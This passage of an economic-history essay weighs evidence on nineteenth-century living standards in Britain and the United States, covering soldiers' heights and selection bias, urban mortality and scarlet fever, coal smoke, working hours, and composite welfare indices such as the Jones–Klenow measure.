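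Zimran (2018), in *Sample-Selection Bias and Height Trends in the Nineteenth-Century United States*, tried to measure the bias directly. To learn which backgrounds made enlistment more likely, he linked soldiers to the census records of their childhood homes and compared them with a random sample of other boys. The method also required a variable that affected enlistment but not height, for which he used Abraham Lincoln's share of the 1860 vote in each boy's home county.

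In counties that supported Lincoln, more men joined the army out of conviction, whatever their job prospects. Elsewhere, a larger share of recruits would have been men with few alternatives. If recruits from pro-Lincoln counties were taller than otherwise similar recruits from other counties, the difference shows how strongly the army attracted shorter men.

With this correction, average height fell by 0.64 inches (1.6 cm) between men born in 1832 and men born in 1860, compared with 1.29 inches without it. The bias came mainly from combining the records of two very different armies. Nearly half of eligible men served in the Union Army, but men born after 1846 were too young for it, and their records come from the peacetime Regular Army, which only about 2% joined. An army that enlists a larger share of men can differ less from the male population as a whole. British records from the First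 World War are therefore more reliable than earlier ones, since about two thirds of men born in the 1890s enlisted, according to VoxEU's *Short poppies*.

In Zimran's corrected series, average height falls by 0.94 inches for men born up to 1846 and then partly recovers. Komlos and A'Hearn find a similar total decline, but theirs includes a further fall in the 1850s and 1860s, so the timing is still uncertain.

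Zimran's correction assumes that county politics was unrelated to height after accounting for property, occupation, region and similar factors. Mroz has also argued that such corrections can fail when several unmeasured factors affect enlistment. Still, two quite different methods both show a fall in height, and the best estimates for the United States range from about half an inch to an inch.

### How secure is the British decline?

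The British decline in height is less certain than the American one. Komlos and A'Hearn can defend the American figures because selection affected all birth years in the Union Army about equally. In the British samples, selection varied between birth years, so comparing men who enlisted at the same time might not remove its effect. Zimran's correction covers only Americans.

The objection applies to some British series more than others. Men born between the 1830s and the early 1850s reached enlistment age from about 1850 onwards, when wages and civilian jobs were improving. The army would therefore have attracted shorter men even if the population had not grown shorter, which could explain much of the fall in Floud's series. Komlos and Cinnirella believe that men born between 1770 and 1800 were shorter too, but these men mostly reached enlistment age when pay was hardly growing. A booming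 job market cannot easily explain their height, though the army's need for men during the wars with France might.

Militia lists from Dorset largely avoid the problem. In the 1790s, parish constables there listed the men aged 18 to 45 who might have to serve, and recorded most of their heights. *Height and health in late eighteenth-century England* (Jaadla, Shaw-Taylor and Davenport, 2020) found that these men averaged 168.7 cm in 1798 and 168.9 cm in 1799, about 5 feet 6½ inches. Married men, who had mostly stopped growing, were about as tall as the older army recruits of the time. Recruits born in the late eighteenth century were therefore probably not much shorter than other men. But the lists cover only two years in one county with no large towns, so they cannot show whether heights were rising or falling.

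Children's heights also have selection problems, although they can show the effects of poor conditions even when a child later catches up. Schneider found that in Boston schools in the 1870s, children of unskilled workers made up half of the five-year-olds but under 5% of the 18-year-olds. Adjusting for the fathers' occupations changes the growth curve little, but those who stayed at school may not have been typical of their social class. Allowing for such biases weakens the evidence that nineteenth-century children had a strong growth spurt at puberty.

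### What could have made people shorter?

Food, illness and work affect height because children grow with the energy left after keeping warm, fighting infection and working. Greater inequality can also lower average height if the poor lose more height than the rich gain. An adult's height reflects about twenty years of these influences, but it may not show a bad period because undernourished children sometimes catch up by growing into their mid-twenties.

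Height alone cannot separate these causes, but comparing groups helps. For the United States, the evidence that food was a cause is fairly strong. Komlos and A'Hearn cite estimates that the country's calorie output fell 11% and its protein output 18% between 1840 and 1850. Farm products more than doubled in price relative to other goods in the antebellum decades, so families had a reason to spend less of their income on food. Wealthy Americans, who could afford the higher prices, did not grow shorter. Enslaved people seem not to have grown shorter either, which Komlos and A'Hearn attribute to owners feeding them enough to keep them working. If disease had worsened everywhere, both groups should have grown shorter too.

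Moving to towns explains less than half of the 0.64-inch fall in average American height. After correcting for selection, Zimran found that men from counties with a town of at least 2,500 people were 0.29 inches shorter than men from entirely rural counties. Average height would have fallen by only that much even if every American had moved from an entirely rural county to one with such a town. Disease could still have mattered more than this suggests if better transport was also spreading it to the countryside.

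In Britain the causes are harder to separate. Cinnirella suggests that rural families lost food and income when Parliament allowed landowners to enclose common land and when cottage industry declined. Cinnirella also compared the ages at which country people and migrants to towns stopped growing, and concluded that urbanization harmed growth.

Britain's reputation for extreme inequality in height comes from comparing some of the poorest boys in the country with some of the richest. Teenage boys from the Marine Society were 10 to 22 cm shorter than cadets at Sandhurst, the officers' academy. In Dorset, Jaadla and colleagues found a much smaller gap between classes, similar to the one among Englishmen born in the mid-twentieth century. They suggest that either everyone ate poorly or disease affected rich and poor alike. But the Dorset men were born before 1782, so inequality could have grown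 later.

Child labour is the hardest cause to test because army records give a recruit's occupation when he enlisted, but not the work he did at eight. A man who called himself a labourer might have spent his childhood in a cotton mill, on a farm or at school.

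## Did death rates rise, and did crowded towns cause it?

Burial records, which cover a much wider range of people than height records do, show no generation-long fall in average life expectancy in England. It rose from about 1760 to 1820, through most of the worst decades for pay, and then stalled until the 1870s. The stall began at about the time wages started to grow. Historians disagree about whether industrial towns caused it, and about whether death rates in those towns rose in the 1830s and 1840s.

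### The national record

Davenport (2020), in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50*, points out that English life expectancy has clearly fallen only once since 1540, between about 1650 and 1750, before there were any factories. Towns at that time were so unhealthy that many needed a constant flow of migrants to maintain their populations. In mid-eighteenth-century London, 300 to 400 of every 1,000 babies died before their first birthday, compared with about 180 in the country as a whole.

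Survival then improved faster in towns than in the countryside. By 1850 babies in Liverpool and Manchester, the most notorious Victorian cities, died at rates no higher than those in small market towns a century earlier. The causes are still unclear, but smallpox control was one of them. Smallpox accounted for 20% of burials in Manchester in the mid-eighteenth century (Davenport 2021, *Mortality, migration and epidemiological change in English cities, 1600-1870*), and deaths from it fell quickly once vaccination spread after 1800. More mothers also seem to have breastfed their babies.

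The improvement stopped after 1820. Life expectancy at birth in England and Wales was 40.4 years in the 1840s and 41.2 in the 1860s. It then rose to 43.0 in the 1870s and 46.1 in the 1890s.

The figures for the first half of the century are the weakest. For the years before 1837, demographers reconstruct families by linking baptisms, marriages and burials in parish registers. This works badly in large towns, where people moved often and many did not belong to the Church of England. The national estimates therefore take their death rates by age from a small sample of parishes, which had shrunk to eight by the early nineteenth century and included no large town. Civil registration of deaths began in 1837, so the source changes in the middle of the period historians are arguing about.

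### How an average can stall while town and country both improve

In 1801 about 30% of the English population lived in towns of at least 2,500 people. By 1851 more than half did. Towns had higher death rates, so this movement alone would have lowered average life expectancy.

Suppose that life expectancy is 44 years in the country and 32 in the towns, and that a quarter of the population lives in towns. Later it has risen to 46 in the country and 36 in the towns, but half the population is now urban:

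before: (¾ × 44) + (¼ × 32) = 41 years

after: (½ × 46) + (½ × 36) = 41 years

Both places have become healthier, but average life expectancy has not changed. If neither had improved, the same migration would have lowered it to 38. The demographer Robert Woods concluded from this arithmetic that the long stall in national life expectancy implies that death rates in towns were falling, because a growing share of the population lived there.

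Life expectancy still fell for some families during the stall. In the example, parents who grew up in the country at the earlier date had a life expectancy of 44, but the children they raised in a town at the later date had one of 36. Some communities had a similar loss when industry came to them. Davenport notes that death rates often rose markedly in communities that shifted from farming to industrial work, even though towns as a whole were much healthier than in the previous century.

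### Did large towns become deadlier in the 1830s and 1840s?

Woods's argument concerns the whole period of the stall, but some decades could have been much worse than others. Szreter and Mooney (1998), in *Urbanization, Mortality, and the Standard of Living Debate*, estimated that life expectancy in towns of more than 100,000 people averaged 29 or 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s. They saw this as a crisis of fast-growing industrial towns that eased somewhat in the 1850s, with no sustained improvement until the 1870s. Szreter blamed the politics of the time, in which small property owners refused to pay for clean and decent towns.

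The estimate for large towns uses data from three cities. Its 1830s figure comes entirely from Glasgow's bills of mortality (regular lists of burials), and its 1840s figure comes from official life tables for Liverpool and Manchester. Szreter and Mooney also pointed to rising death rates in the northern town of Carlisle and in a group of industrializing villages, but the estimate does not include these places.

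Davenport found problems with both life tables. The Liverpool life table, which gave a life expectancy of 25.7 years, used deaths from 1841 alone. The Manchester life table, which gave 25.3 years, covered only the most urban parts of the district, home to 163,561 of its 192,403 people. The death rate was 35 per 1,000 in those parts and 21 per 1,000 in the rest, so the result is not comparable with later figures for the whole district. Davenport recalculated life expectancy for the central districts of seven cities, using all deaths from 1838 to 1844. The later figures in the table are Szreter and Mooney's own.

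| City | 1838–44 | 1851–60 | 1861–70 | 1871–80 | 1891–1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham | 36 | 35 | 35 | 37 | 38 |
| Bradford | 38 | 37 | 36 | 38 | 44 |
| Bristol | 33 | 35 | 36 | 37 | 43 |
| Liverpool | 27 | 27 | 25 | 28 | 30 |
| Manchester | 28 | 30 | 29 | 32 | 36 |
| Newcastle | 35 | 34 | 34 | 37 | 42 |
| Sheffield | 35 | 34 | 33 | 35 | 39 |
| Average | 33 | 33 | 33 | 35 | 39 |

Life expectancy in these cities was very low, but it was no lower around 1840 than in the 1860s. It was much lower in Liverpool and Manchester than in the others, so those two don't represent large towns in general. Both had many destitute Irish migrants. The famine of the late 1840s also distorted Liverpool's statistics, because thousands of refugees arrived desperately ill in 1846 and 1847, and most of the survivors had left before the 1851 census.

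The table cannot rule out a fall in life expectancy before 1838, because no comparable figures exist for any large English town in those years. Glasgow's burial lists show that life expectancy there dropped between the 1820s and the 1830s. One Scottish city is weak evidence for a national urban crisis, but Glasgow is the only large British town with figures for both decades.

### Young children and scarlet fever

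Davenport accepts that deaths rose in the 1830s, but mainly among children aged one to four, and in the countryside as well as in towns. To show this, she compared the eight sample parishes in 1825–37 with the larger registration districts around them after 1837. The second column of the table averages her figures for the eight places.

| Period | Children dying between their first and fifth birthdays, per 1,000 | Scarlet fever's share of deaths at ages 1–4 |
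|---|---|---|
| 1825–37 | 76 | unknown |
| 1838–44 | 96 | 7–9% (Manchester, Glasgow and Perth) |
| 1851–60 | 99 | 13.3% (England and Wales) |
| 1861–70 | 94 | 14.8% |
| 1871–80 | 80 | 13.1% |
| 1881–90 | 70 | 3.6% |

Deaths of babies under one rose less, by about 11% between the first two periods. The largest jump in child deaths was in Morchard Bishop, an isolated farming parish in Devon, where the rate rose from 48 to 86.

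The rise in child deaths appears just where parish registers give way to civil registration, so it could simply reflect registration districts containing more town dwellers than the parishes did. Davenport compared their population densities and found little difference, except around Gedling, an industrial village whose district included part of Nottingham. A general fault in the records would probably also have distorted the death rates for babies, older children and adults, but at national level these run smoothly from one source to the other.

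Early childhood deaths also rose in Paris, in Marseilles and in both town and country in Sweden. Rapid industrial growth cannot have caused the sharp rise in deaths among Stockholm's young children in the 1840s, because the city's population and economy hardly grew in the first half of the century. In Quebec, however, death rates appear to have fallen throughout the century even though its towns grew very fast.

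Davenport mainly suspects scarlet fever, a bacterial infection that spreads easily among children. British doctors treated many cases in the first three decades of the nineteenth century, but few patients died. From the 1830s it caused large, deadly epidemics in British and American cities, and in the following decades in Scandinavia, where it spread from ports to inland towns. By mid-century it was the leading cause of death among children aged one to nine in England. Demographers widely believe that the bacteria began killing a larger share of infected children, then became milder again after about 1870.

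Szreter and Mooney (2020), in *Scarlet Fever and nineteenth-century mortality trends. A Reply to Romola Davenport*, argued that scarlet fever came too late to explain the turning points in urban death rates. In their reading of the records, it had no significant effect until the 1840s, was most severe from the 1850s and declined sharply only in 1880–85, trailing those turning points by a decade or more. In the published version, *Scarlet fever and nineteenth‐century mortality trends*, Szreter and Mooney (2021) also called the evidence from abroad and from the countryside weak. They continued to credit the later improvement to public health measures that began in earnest in the late 1860s.

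In *Nineteenth‐century mortality trends*, Davenport (2021) replied that urban life expectancy still showed no dramatic drop when she used Szreter and Mooney's method. She also presented new evidence that scarlet fever was already a major cause of death among children in the late 1830s and 1840s, in rural as well as urban areas.

The figures in the table allow a rough check on the timing. Child deaths rose by about 20 per 1,000 between 1825–37 and 1838–44. If scarlet fever caused 7 to 9% of child deaths in the later period, it killed about 7 or 8 children per 1,000, at most two fifths of the rise. By the 1860s it was killing about 14 per 1,000, or roughly three quarters of the difference from the 1825–37 level. Scarlet fever explains only about a quarter of the fall in child deaths in the 1870s but most of the fall in the 1880s. These estimates mix local with national figures, and the early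 shares come from towns, where other diseases killed more children than in the countryside. The estimates suggest that Szreter and Mooney are partly right about timing, because something besides scarlet fever was killing more children in the late 1830s and fewer in the 1870s. But bad government in industrial towns cannot explain why so many more children died in rural Devon.

More sickness in childhood could have stunted the survivors, which would fit the fall in height that Floud and colleagues found among British men born between the 1830s and the early 1850s. But French and Swedish conscripts grew taller over the century even though child deaths rose in their countries too, which is evidence against this explanation.

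### How crowded towns killed people

An epidemic that also struck villages doesn't explain why death rates stayed much higher in towns than in the countryside. In the 1840s, about 30% of one-year-olds in central Liverpool died before age five. Crowding raised death rates in several ways.

When thousands of households share a small area, sewage easily reaches wells, rivers and food, spreading cholera, typhoid and dysentery. Cholera was the most feared of these, and in 1849 it killed more than 5 in every 1,000 people in Hull, Leeds, Liverpool, Wolverhampton and London. But it had little effect on long-run life expectancy, because it came in only four epidemics between 1831 and 1866 and was mild in most textile towns and almost absent from Birmingham.

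Diarrhoea among infants did more lasting damage. Breastfeeding gave English babies some protection, because a breastfed baby swallows little dirty water or food. In the 1860s, 21% of babies in Liverpool died in their first year, compared with 40% in Munich, where fewer mothers breastfed. Davenport notes that English cities' water improved markedly between 1850 and 1900, but infant deaths from diarrhoea did not fall until later, perhaps because flies carried germs from privies that did not use water.

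Measles can keep spreading only where there are children who have never had it. In a village, most children soon catch it, and it may not return for years. In a city, enough babies are born to sustain a new epidemic every few years, so children catch the disease younger, when it is more likely to kill them. Woods therefore expected some rise in child deaths as towns grew, whatever their wealth or sanitation. The data from the 1860s fit this explanation. The denser the district, the more children died between the ages of one and four, with no sign of levelling off. Above a fairly low density, further crowding made little difference to deaths among babies under one.

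Tuberculosis was the main killer of young adults, causing over 40% of deaths between the ages of 15 and 34 in the 1850s. It flourished in crowded and badly ventilated rooms, but urban death rates probably understate the harm, because people could live with the disease for months or years and many migrants who fell ill seem to have gone home to their villages. London's recorded death rate from tuberculosis was surprisingly low for women of this age, while the rate in the rural counties that supplied its migrants was extremely high.

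**Coal smoke.** No one measured air pollution systematically in the 1850s, so Beach and Hanlon (2018), in *Coal Smoke and Mortality in an Early Industrial Economy*, inferred it from the jobs people did. The census of 1851 recorded how many people worked in each industry in each district, and other sources show how much coal an industry burned per worker. Multiplying the two and adding up the industries gives an estimate of a district's industrial coal use:

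coal use = sum over industries of (local workers × coal burned per worker)

Districts that burned more coal might have been unhealthy for other reasons, such as poverty or dangerous work. Beach and Hanlon therefore compared otherwise similar districts on opposite sides of major coal-burning areas, where the prevailing wind blew more smoke onto one side than the other. Death rates were higher in the downwind districts. From these comparisons, Beach and Hanlon estimate that one standard deviation more coal use, roughly the difference between a typical district and a fairly smoky one, raised infant mortality by 6 to 8%. Industrial coal smoke explains about a third of the urban penalty in 1851–60, the excess of death rates in towns over those in the countryside.

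Smoke shortened life expectancy by more than 5% in the most polluted cities, including Manchester and Sheffield, according to the Economic History Society's *Effects of Coal-Based Air Pollution on Mortality Rates* (2018). In a city where people lived 30 years on average, that is about a year and a half. *Pollution and Mortality in the 19th Century* (Hanlon, 2015) used different methods and attributed about 40% of the urban penalty (the extra mortality in towns compared with the countryside) to pollution, somewhat more than the 2018 paper did. It also found higher death rates in smokier places among workers in the same occupation, so class and income differences are unlikely to explain the result.

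The wind comparison is some of the better causal evidence in this debate. It shows that smoke made industrial towns deadlier than other places, but because it covers a single decade, it doesn't show how much smoke contributed to the stall after 1820. Coal use also kept growing after 1870, when life expectancy was rising. Hanlon estimates that the growth in industrial coal use between 1851 and 1900 reduced life expectancy by at least 0.57 years, so by then smoke was slowing the improvement but not preventing it.

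### Cheaply built cities and the pay to live in them

People kept moving to towns despite the danger partly because towns paid more. The economic historian Jeffrey Williamson studied how much of the extra pay compensated for bad conditions, and why the conditions were so bad.

Britain invested a smaller share of its national income during the Industrial Revolution than later industrializing countries did. Houses, streets and drains are expensive, and they need to be in place before people arrive. *Coping with City Growth during the British Industrial Revolution* (Williamson 1990) describes migrants crowding into dense slums with few services, and a constant inflow that made it hard for cities to catch up. Building cheaply left more money for other uses, but it made residents sicker and shortened their lives.

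The pay premium also affects the wage evidence. Suppose a labourer earns 10 shillings a week in a village and 13 in a city. Higher rent takes one of the extra shillings and another just compensates him for the smoke and filth, so he is better off by only one shilling. As the population moved to towns, average wages would rise by more than workers' welfare did, because part of the increase would only offset higher rents and worse conditions.

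Williamson (1981), in *Urban Disamenities, Dark Satanic Mills, and the British Standard of Living Debate*, tried to measure this compensation, using infant mortality as the best single indicator of how bad a town's living conditions were. Between 1813 and 1830, infant mortality in six large towns was 1.73 times the national average. Williamson still found the effect on wages "trivial", so wage series need little correction for it.

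The harm could have been large even though the premium was small, because migrants would have accepted little extra pay if work was scarce at home or if they did not know the risks. Most of the risk also fell on the children they had later. Most migrants were teenagers or single young adults, and death rates between the ages of 25 and 64 varied much less with population density than those of small children. In 1851, 77% of adults in Liverpool had been born elsewhere.

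*Coal Smoke and the Costs of the Industrial Revolution* found that local coal use substantially reduced cities' employment growth between 1851 and 1911. Smoke may have made workers less willing to move to these cities, or less productive once they were there. Either effect would be hard to reconcile with the view that bad conditions hardly affected the urban economy.

### How much of the stall came from industrial towns?

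A rough calculation suggests that the growth of towns held back life expectancy more than scarlet fever did. Between 1820 and 1870, the urban share of the population rose by about 30 percentage points. In the 1850s, people in city centres lived between 3 and 11 years less than people in the more rural districts nearby. If the gap between towns in general and the country was in that range, moving 30% of the population from the country to towns lowered national life expectancy by about one to three years.

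In the eight sample districts, scarlet fever at its peak seems to have caused about 14 extra deaths per 1,000 one-year-olds. A child who reached five could expect roughly 50 more years of life, so these deaths took a little over half a year off life expectancy at birth. The national loss was probably somewhat larger, perhaps close to a year, because the disease also killed older children and was worse in towns.

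Both losses are large for a period in which the average hardly changed. For comparison, life expectancy rose by about five years between the 1860s and the 1890s.

Industry itself caused only part of the loss from town growth. If coal smoke caused a third of the gap between town and country, it accounts for between a few months and a year of that loss. Most of the rest came from infections that had made towns dangerous long before there were factories. But industry drew people into towns so quickly that it is fair to attribute much of the loss from their move to it, even though it did not create most of the danger. Scarlet fever would have come anyway, as it did to Stockholm and rural Sweden, but crowding raised the number of children it killed.

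## Adding the measures together: when was welfare lower, and for whom?

The separate measures of welfare place the bad decades of early industrialization at different times.

| Measure | Worst period | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption wage | 1790–1830: almost no growth | British workers |
| Height | Births from the 1830s to the early 1850s on one estimate, most of 1750–1850 on others | Mainly soldiers |
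| Life expectancy | 1820 to the 1870s: stalled, but did not fall | England |
| Deaths at ages 1–4 | Late 1830s to the 1860s | Eight English districts |
| Hours of work | Rose steeply from 1760 to 1800, then stayed high | Men in London and the North |
| Income inequality | Rose from 1759 to 1798, then stayed high | England and Wales |

Between 1760 and 1800 people worked longer and incomes became less equal, but fewer babies died. In the 1840s wages were rising while young children died at high rates. In *Capital, Productivity, and Human Welfare Since 1870*, Gallardo-Albarrán (2024) points out that even a reader who looks at each indicator separately has to decide which ones matter most.

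### How a composite welfare measure works

The best-known composite measure is the United Nations' Human Development Index (HDI), which covers income, health and education. It scores each by a country's position between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum, and gives the three scores equal weight. Crafts calculated that England's HDI rose by almost 50% between 1760 and 1850, mostly after 1800. When Voth replaced life expectancy with average height, the index rose by only about 20%, nearly all of it before 1820. *Some dimensions of the 'quality of life' during the British industrial revolution* likewise found that conclusions about living standards depend on the weights, and argued that historians had overemphasized heights.

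The equal weights have no particular justification, and the HDI leaves out working hours and inequality. Gallardo-Albarrán and de Jong (2021), in *Optimism or pessimism?*, used a method that the economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow had developed for comparing modern countries. It converts every change into income by asking what rise or fall in income would be exactly as good or bad. The welfare of an average person in a given year is:

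welfare = e × [ū + log c + v(l) − σ²/2]

- **e** is life expectancy at birth. Everything in the brackets describes one year of life, so multiplying by e gives a whole life.
- **ū** is the value of being alive for a year, apart from what the person consumes.
- **log c** is the logarithm of average annual consumption, for which historians usually substitute real wages. The logarithm makes a 10% rise worth the same to a poor person as to a rich one.
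- **v(l)** is the value of leisure. Economists estimate it from how much more people work when pay rises.
- **σ²** is the variance of log consumption, a measure of inequality. Subtracting half of it reflects the risk of ending up poorer than the average.

To compare two years, the method finds the factor λ by which income in the later year would have to be divided to make life then exactly as good as in the earlier year. If subscript 0 marks the earlier year and 1 the later one, the answer is a sum of four parts:

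log λ = [(e₁ − e₀) ÷ e₁] × [ū + log c₀ + v(l₀) − σ₀²/2] + [log c₁ − log c₀] + [v(l₁) − v(l₀)] − ½[σ₁² − σ₀²]

The four parts are the contributions of health, income, leisure and equality. If λ is 1.1, life has improved as much as it would have with a 10% rise in income.

The value of ū largely determines how much health counts. Economists derive it from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs, which was much lower in the past than it is now. In *Growth or stagnation?*, Gallardo-Albarrán and García-Gómez (2021) applied the formula without the leisure term to Alcoy, an industrial town in Spain. They valued a life in 1910 at 30 times Spain's GDP per person, whereas studies of the United States in recent years use about 130 times. Even at the lower value, health accounted for most of the measured gain. Male life expectancy in Alcoy rose from 26 to 35 years between 1860 and 1910,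 which was equivalent to a 58% rise in income, while men's real wages rose by about 3%.

### A fall to 1800 and a recovery by about 1820

Gallardo-Albarrán and de Jong found that welfare in England fell by about 0.3% a year from 1760 to 1800 and then rose by almost 0.7% a year until 1850. *Industrialization, health and human welfare* (Gallardo Albarrán, 2022) breaks down the earlier fall. Real wages declined by almost 0.3% a year, but life expectancy rose by five years, which more than made up for the lost income. Longer working hours and greater inequality turned this small net gain into a loss. After 1800, working hours and inequality stopped rising, life expectancy levelled off at about 40, and higher wages produced most of the improvement.

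A fall of 0.3% a year from 1760 to 1800 adds up to about 11%. Growth of 0.7% a year would make up that loss in 17 years, so welfare would have returned to its 1760 level in about 1817. The published totals give nearly the same answer. Welfare in 1850 was 22% higher than in 1760, and AIER, an American free-market think tank, reports that it rose by 39% between 1800 and 1850. Welfare in 1800 was therefore 12% below its 1760 level (1.22 ÷ 1.39 = 0.88), and it recovered in about 1820.

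These dates assume steady growth after 1800, but Gallardo-Albarrán thinks the improvement began after the Napoleonic Wars. If welfare stayed at its 1800 level until 1815 and then rose steadily to the 1850 figure, it recovered in about 1829. On either path, welfare was below its starting level for more than fifty years, so this was a welfare dip and not just a lag.

AIER concludes that even the worst case shows a momentous improvement in the lives of the poorest. That may fairly describe 1850, although the index measures an average worker, not the poorest. The improvement would have meant little to someone who started work in 1765 and died in 1815.

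### How much the result depends on the data

The fall in welfare before 1800 is the small difference between large gains and slightly larger losses, so a moderate change to any of them can remove it.

**Wages.** In Gallardo-Albarrán and de Jong's estimates, real wages fall by about 11% between 1760 and 1800. In Crafts's table, the consumption wage rises by 9% between 1770 and 1800. If we used Crafts's figure instead and assumed that wages didn't change during the 1760s, welfare would be 8% higher in 1800 than in 1760, rather than 12% lower (0.88 × 1.09 ÷ 0.89 = 1.08). Poor harvests around 1800 also make that year's wages look unusually low.

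**Inequality.** Robert Allen's social tables put the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for complete equality to 1 for complete inequality, at 0.53 in 1759 and 0.60 in 1798. If the logarithms of incomes follow a bell curve, as the formula assumes, their variance σ² rises from about 1.04 to 1.42. Half that increase is 0.19, which is equivalent to a 17% cut in everyone's income. By this rough calculation, the rise in inequality alone is enough to produce the dip.

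That penalty is probably too large. The formula subtracts σ²/2 from the logarithm of average income to get the logarithm of median income. This makes sense if the average includes landlords and merchants. Workers' wages already exclude those incomes, so subtracting the gap between classes counts some of the workers' disadvantage twice. If landlords became richer while wages stayed the same, the index would fall even though no worker had become poorer.

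The five extra years of life were worth at least as much as the 11% of income that workers lost. If health were given no weight, welfare would therefore have fallen by at least 22% by 1800. Doubling the weight on health would remove nearly all of the fall or turn it into a gain.

**The starting year.** Gallardo-Albarrán's earlier paper, *A composite perspective on British living standards during the Industrial Revolution* (2016), starts in 1781 and finds that welfare rose throughout, first because of better health and from the 1810s because of higher wages. The Economic History Society's *British wellbeing 1780-1850* finds that welfare stagnated only in the 1840s, when health declined. Both papers leave out the first twenty years of the period in which working hours lengthened.

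The 2016 paper also found that disagreements between wage series matter less once health and leisure are included. This is true of the total gain by 1850, because much of it came from health. But the disagreements still matter for dating the dip, because when gains and losses nearly cancel out, a small change in wages can turn a net gain into a net loss, or the reverse.

A welfare dip between 1760 and about 1820 is therefore possible but not established. The evidence for a lag is stronger, because even with the more favourable wage figures, estimated welfare in 1800 is only slightly above its 1760 level.

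### Were longer hours chosen or forced?

The evidence on hours comes from criminal trials. Witnesses often said under oath what they were doing when they saw a crime, so their statements work like a survey that asks people at random moments what they are doing. In *The Longest Years*, Voth (2001) collected such statements from London and the North of England. He gave more weight to times of day with few reported crimes, and converted the share of witnesses who were at work into annual hours. For example, if 45% of witnesses were working during the 16 waking hours, the average working day was 7 hours and 12 minutes.

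By this method, men worked 2,576 hours a year in 1760, 3,328 in 1800 and 3,356 in 1830. Averaged over all 52 weeks, that is an increase from about 50 hours a week to 64. Voth is confident that hours rose, but not about how much. The increase between 1760 and 1800 was probably between 356 and 1,148 hours a year, and the figure for 1830 is based on only 194 witnesses. Hours may also have risen later in some places. Other historians argue that workers around Birmingham kept "Saint Monday", the custom of taking Mondays off, until after 1850.

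The loss of leisure offset most of the growth in consumption. Consumption per person grew by 0.38% a year between 1760 and 1830, or about 30% in total. Voth valued each lost hour of leisure at what people consumed per hour worked and subtracted this from consumption, which left growth of 0.04 or 0.05% a year, or 3 or 4% over the seventy years.

Whether this was a real loss depends on why people worked more. The historian Jan de Vries argued that families in this period worked longer, in an "industrious revolution", to buy new goods such as tea, sugar and cotton clothes. If so, they thought the goods were worth the effort. They may also have had some money to spare, because the Economic History Society's *Family standards of living in England over the very long run* reports that in the centuries before industrialization, families needed less and less work from women and children to maintain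 a stable standard of living, and could spend a growing share of their income in the market.

The other explanation is that food became more expensive and people had to work longer to eat as well as before. *The Transformation of Labor Supply in the Pre-Industrial World* suggests a way to tell the two apart. In its model, more expensive necessities and cheaper pleasures can both lengthen the working year, but only cheaper pleasures make people more inclined to work longer when pay rises. Workers in poor economies often took more time off when wages rose, because they could cover their needs sooner.

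People who work more in order to buy more should end up with higher incomes. In Gallardo-Albarrán and de Jong's figures, real wages fell while hours rose by more than a quarter, which looks like hardship. In Crafts's figures, wages rose a little, so some families may have been buying extras, but the gain was small for so much more work. Necessity therefore seems to explain the longer hours better for most labourers between 1760 and 1800, while choice may have mattered more for better-paid workers in towns.

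Factories were probably not the main cause of the increase in average working hours. In Voth's breakdown by sector, men in manufacturing already worked about 3,600 hours a year in the mid-eighteenth century and did not work longer later. Hours rose in trade and services. On farms they rose from about 2,300 to 3,400 by 1800, then fell to 2,800 by 1830. The farm figures come from no more than 35 witnesses at each date, so they are only suggestive.

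### Women, children and farm workers

Most wage series cover men, as do Voth's estimates of working hours, so they miss one of the largest losses of the period. Hand spinning was the most common paid work for women in much of the English countryside, and the machines of the late eighteenth century destroyed it within a few decades. Suppose a labourer earned 8 shillings a week and his wife earned 2 by spinning. If his real wage rose by 10% and she lost her work, the family's real income would fall by 12%, from 10 shillings to 8.8, but a series of men's wages would show only the 10% rise.

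Historians disagree about how much spinners earned. Jane Humphries criticized Allen's account of eighteenth-century Britain as a high-wage economy, partly because of the evidence on women's and children's pay. Allen (2013) replied in *The High Wage Economy and the Industrial Revolution* with new evidence that women and children shared in the high wages, and argued that a rise in women's pay around 1700 had made spinning machinery much more profitable. If Allen is right, spinners lost fairly good earnings to the machines. If they were poorly paid, each lost less money, but their families had less to fall back on.

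Children's work is harder to add to an index because it raises a family's income. A boy who leaves school at eight to work in a mill makes his household look better off, although he loses schooling and perhaps harms his health for life. Gallardo-Albarrán and de Jong acknowledge that their measure leaves out education. Humphries studied more than 600 autobiographies by working men for *Childhood and Child Labour in the British Industrial Revolution* (2010) and found that child labour increased between 1790 and 1850. The men partly blamed mechanization and the division of labour. They also described large families and dead or absent fathers, which left mothers dependent on their children's earnings. A measure based on a typical family with a working father misses these households.

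Farm labourers had several reasons to do worse than average. Their wives lost spinning work, enclosure took away common land, and on Voth's tentative figures their hours rose the most before 1800. No composite index follows them separately in England, but the one for Alcoy has separate figures for men in agriculture. Their welfare index fell from 168 to 100 between 1900 and 1910, because their real wages dropped by almost half, while the index for the average man barely changed, rising from 99 to 100. Hardly any men in Alcoy still worked on farms by then, so their loss had almost no effect on the average.

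### Why an average can hide a lifelong loss

A composite index describes an imaginary person who lives a whole life under the conditions of a single year. Jones and Klenow (2016), in *Appendix for “Beyond GDP?”*, warn that their method therefore captures transitions poorly. Real people live through decades of changing conditions, and they may die before average welfare recovers.

On Gallardo-Albarrán and de Jong's figures, someone who started work at 15 in 1780 did so when welfare was about 6% below its 1760 level. Welfare reached its lowest point when this person was 35 and recovered when they were in their mid-fifties. Over those four decades it averaged about 7% below the 1760 level, a mild loss that lasted nearly their whole working life.

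People in a declining trade can lose much more than the average worker. If nine workers in ten gain 5% and the tenth loses 45%, the average does not change. Later growth may not help the tenth worker, because employers in new industries often prefer to train the young. The average then recovers partly because people with the old skills retire or die and better-paid newcomers replace them, as eventually happened with the hand-loom weavers.

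Health gains also differ by age. Adults gain little when life expectancy rises mainly because fewer infants die. In Alcoy, male life expectancy at birth rose by nine years, but the expected remaining life of a 15-year-old rose by less than four, and leaving out the youngest cut the measured growth in welfare by more than half. Much of England's improvement before 1800 also came from more infants and young children surviving. If only half of the health gain reached people already at work, their welfare fell by at least 17% by 1800, rather than 12%.

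The extra years lived by children who survived should count as a gain, and the formula includes them through life expectancy. But their survival can also lower average pay. If 90 people earn £20 a year and 10 others, who would once have died as babies, grow up to earn £10, average pay falls from £20 to £19 although nobody has lost anything.

Britain's population grew by about 75% between 1770 and 1820. With that much growth, total welfare, added up over every life worth living, would have risen a lot even if average welfare had fallen by a tenth. But the total is a poor guide to whether ordinary people suffered in the transition, because additional lives do not compensate a spinner who lost her income. The best way to answer that question is to compare the same people, or the same kind of family, before and after the change.

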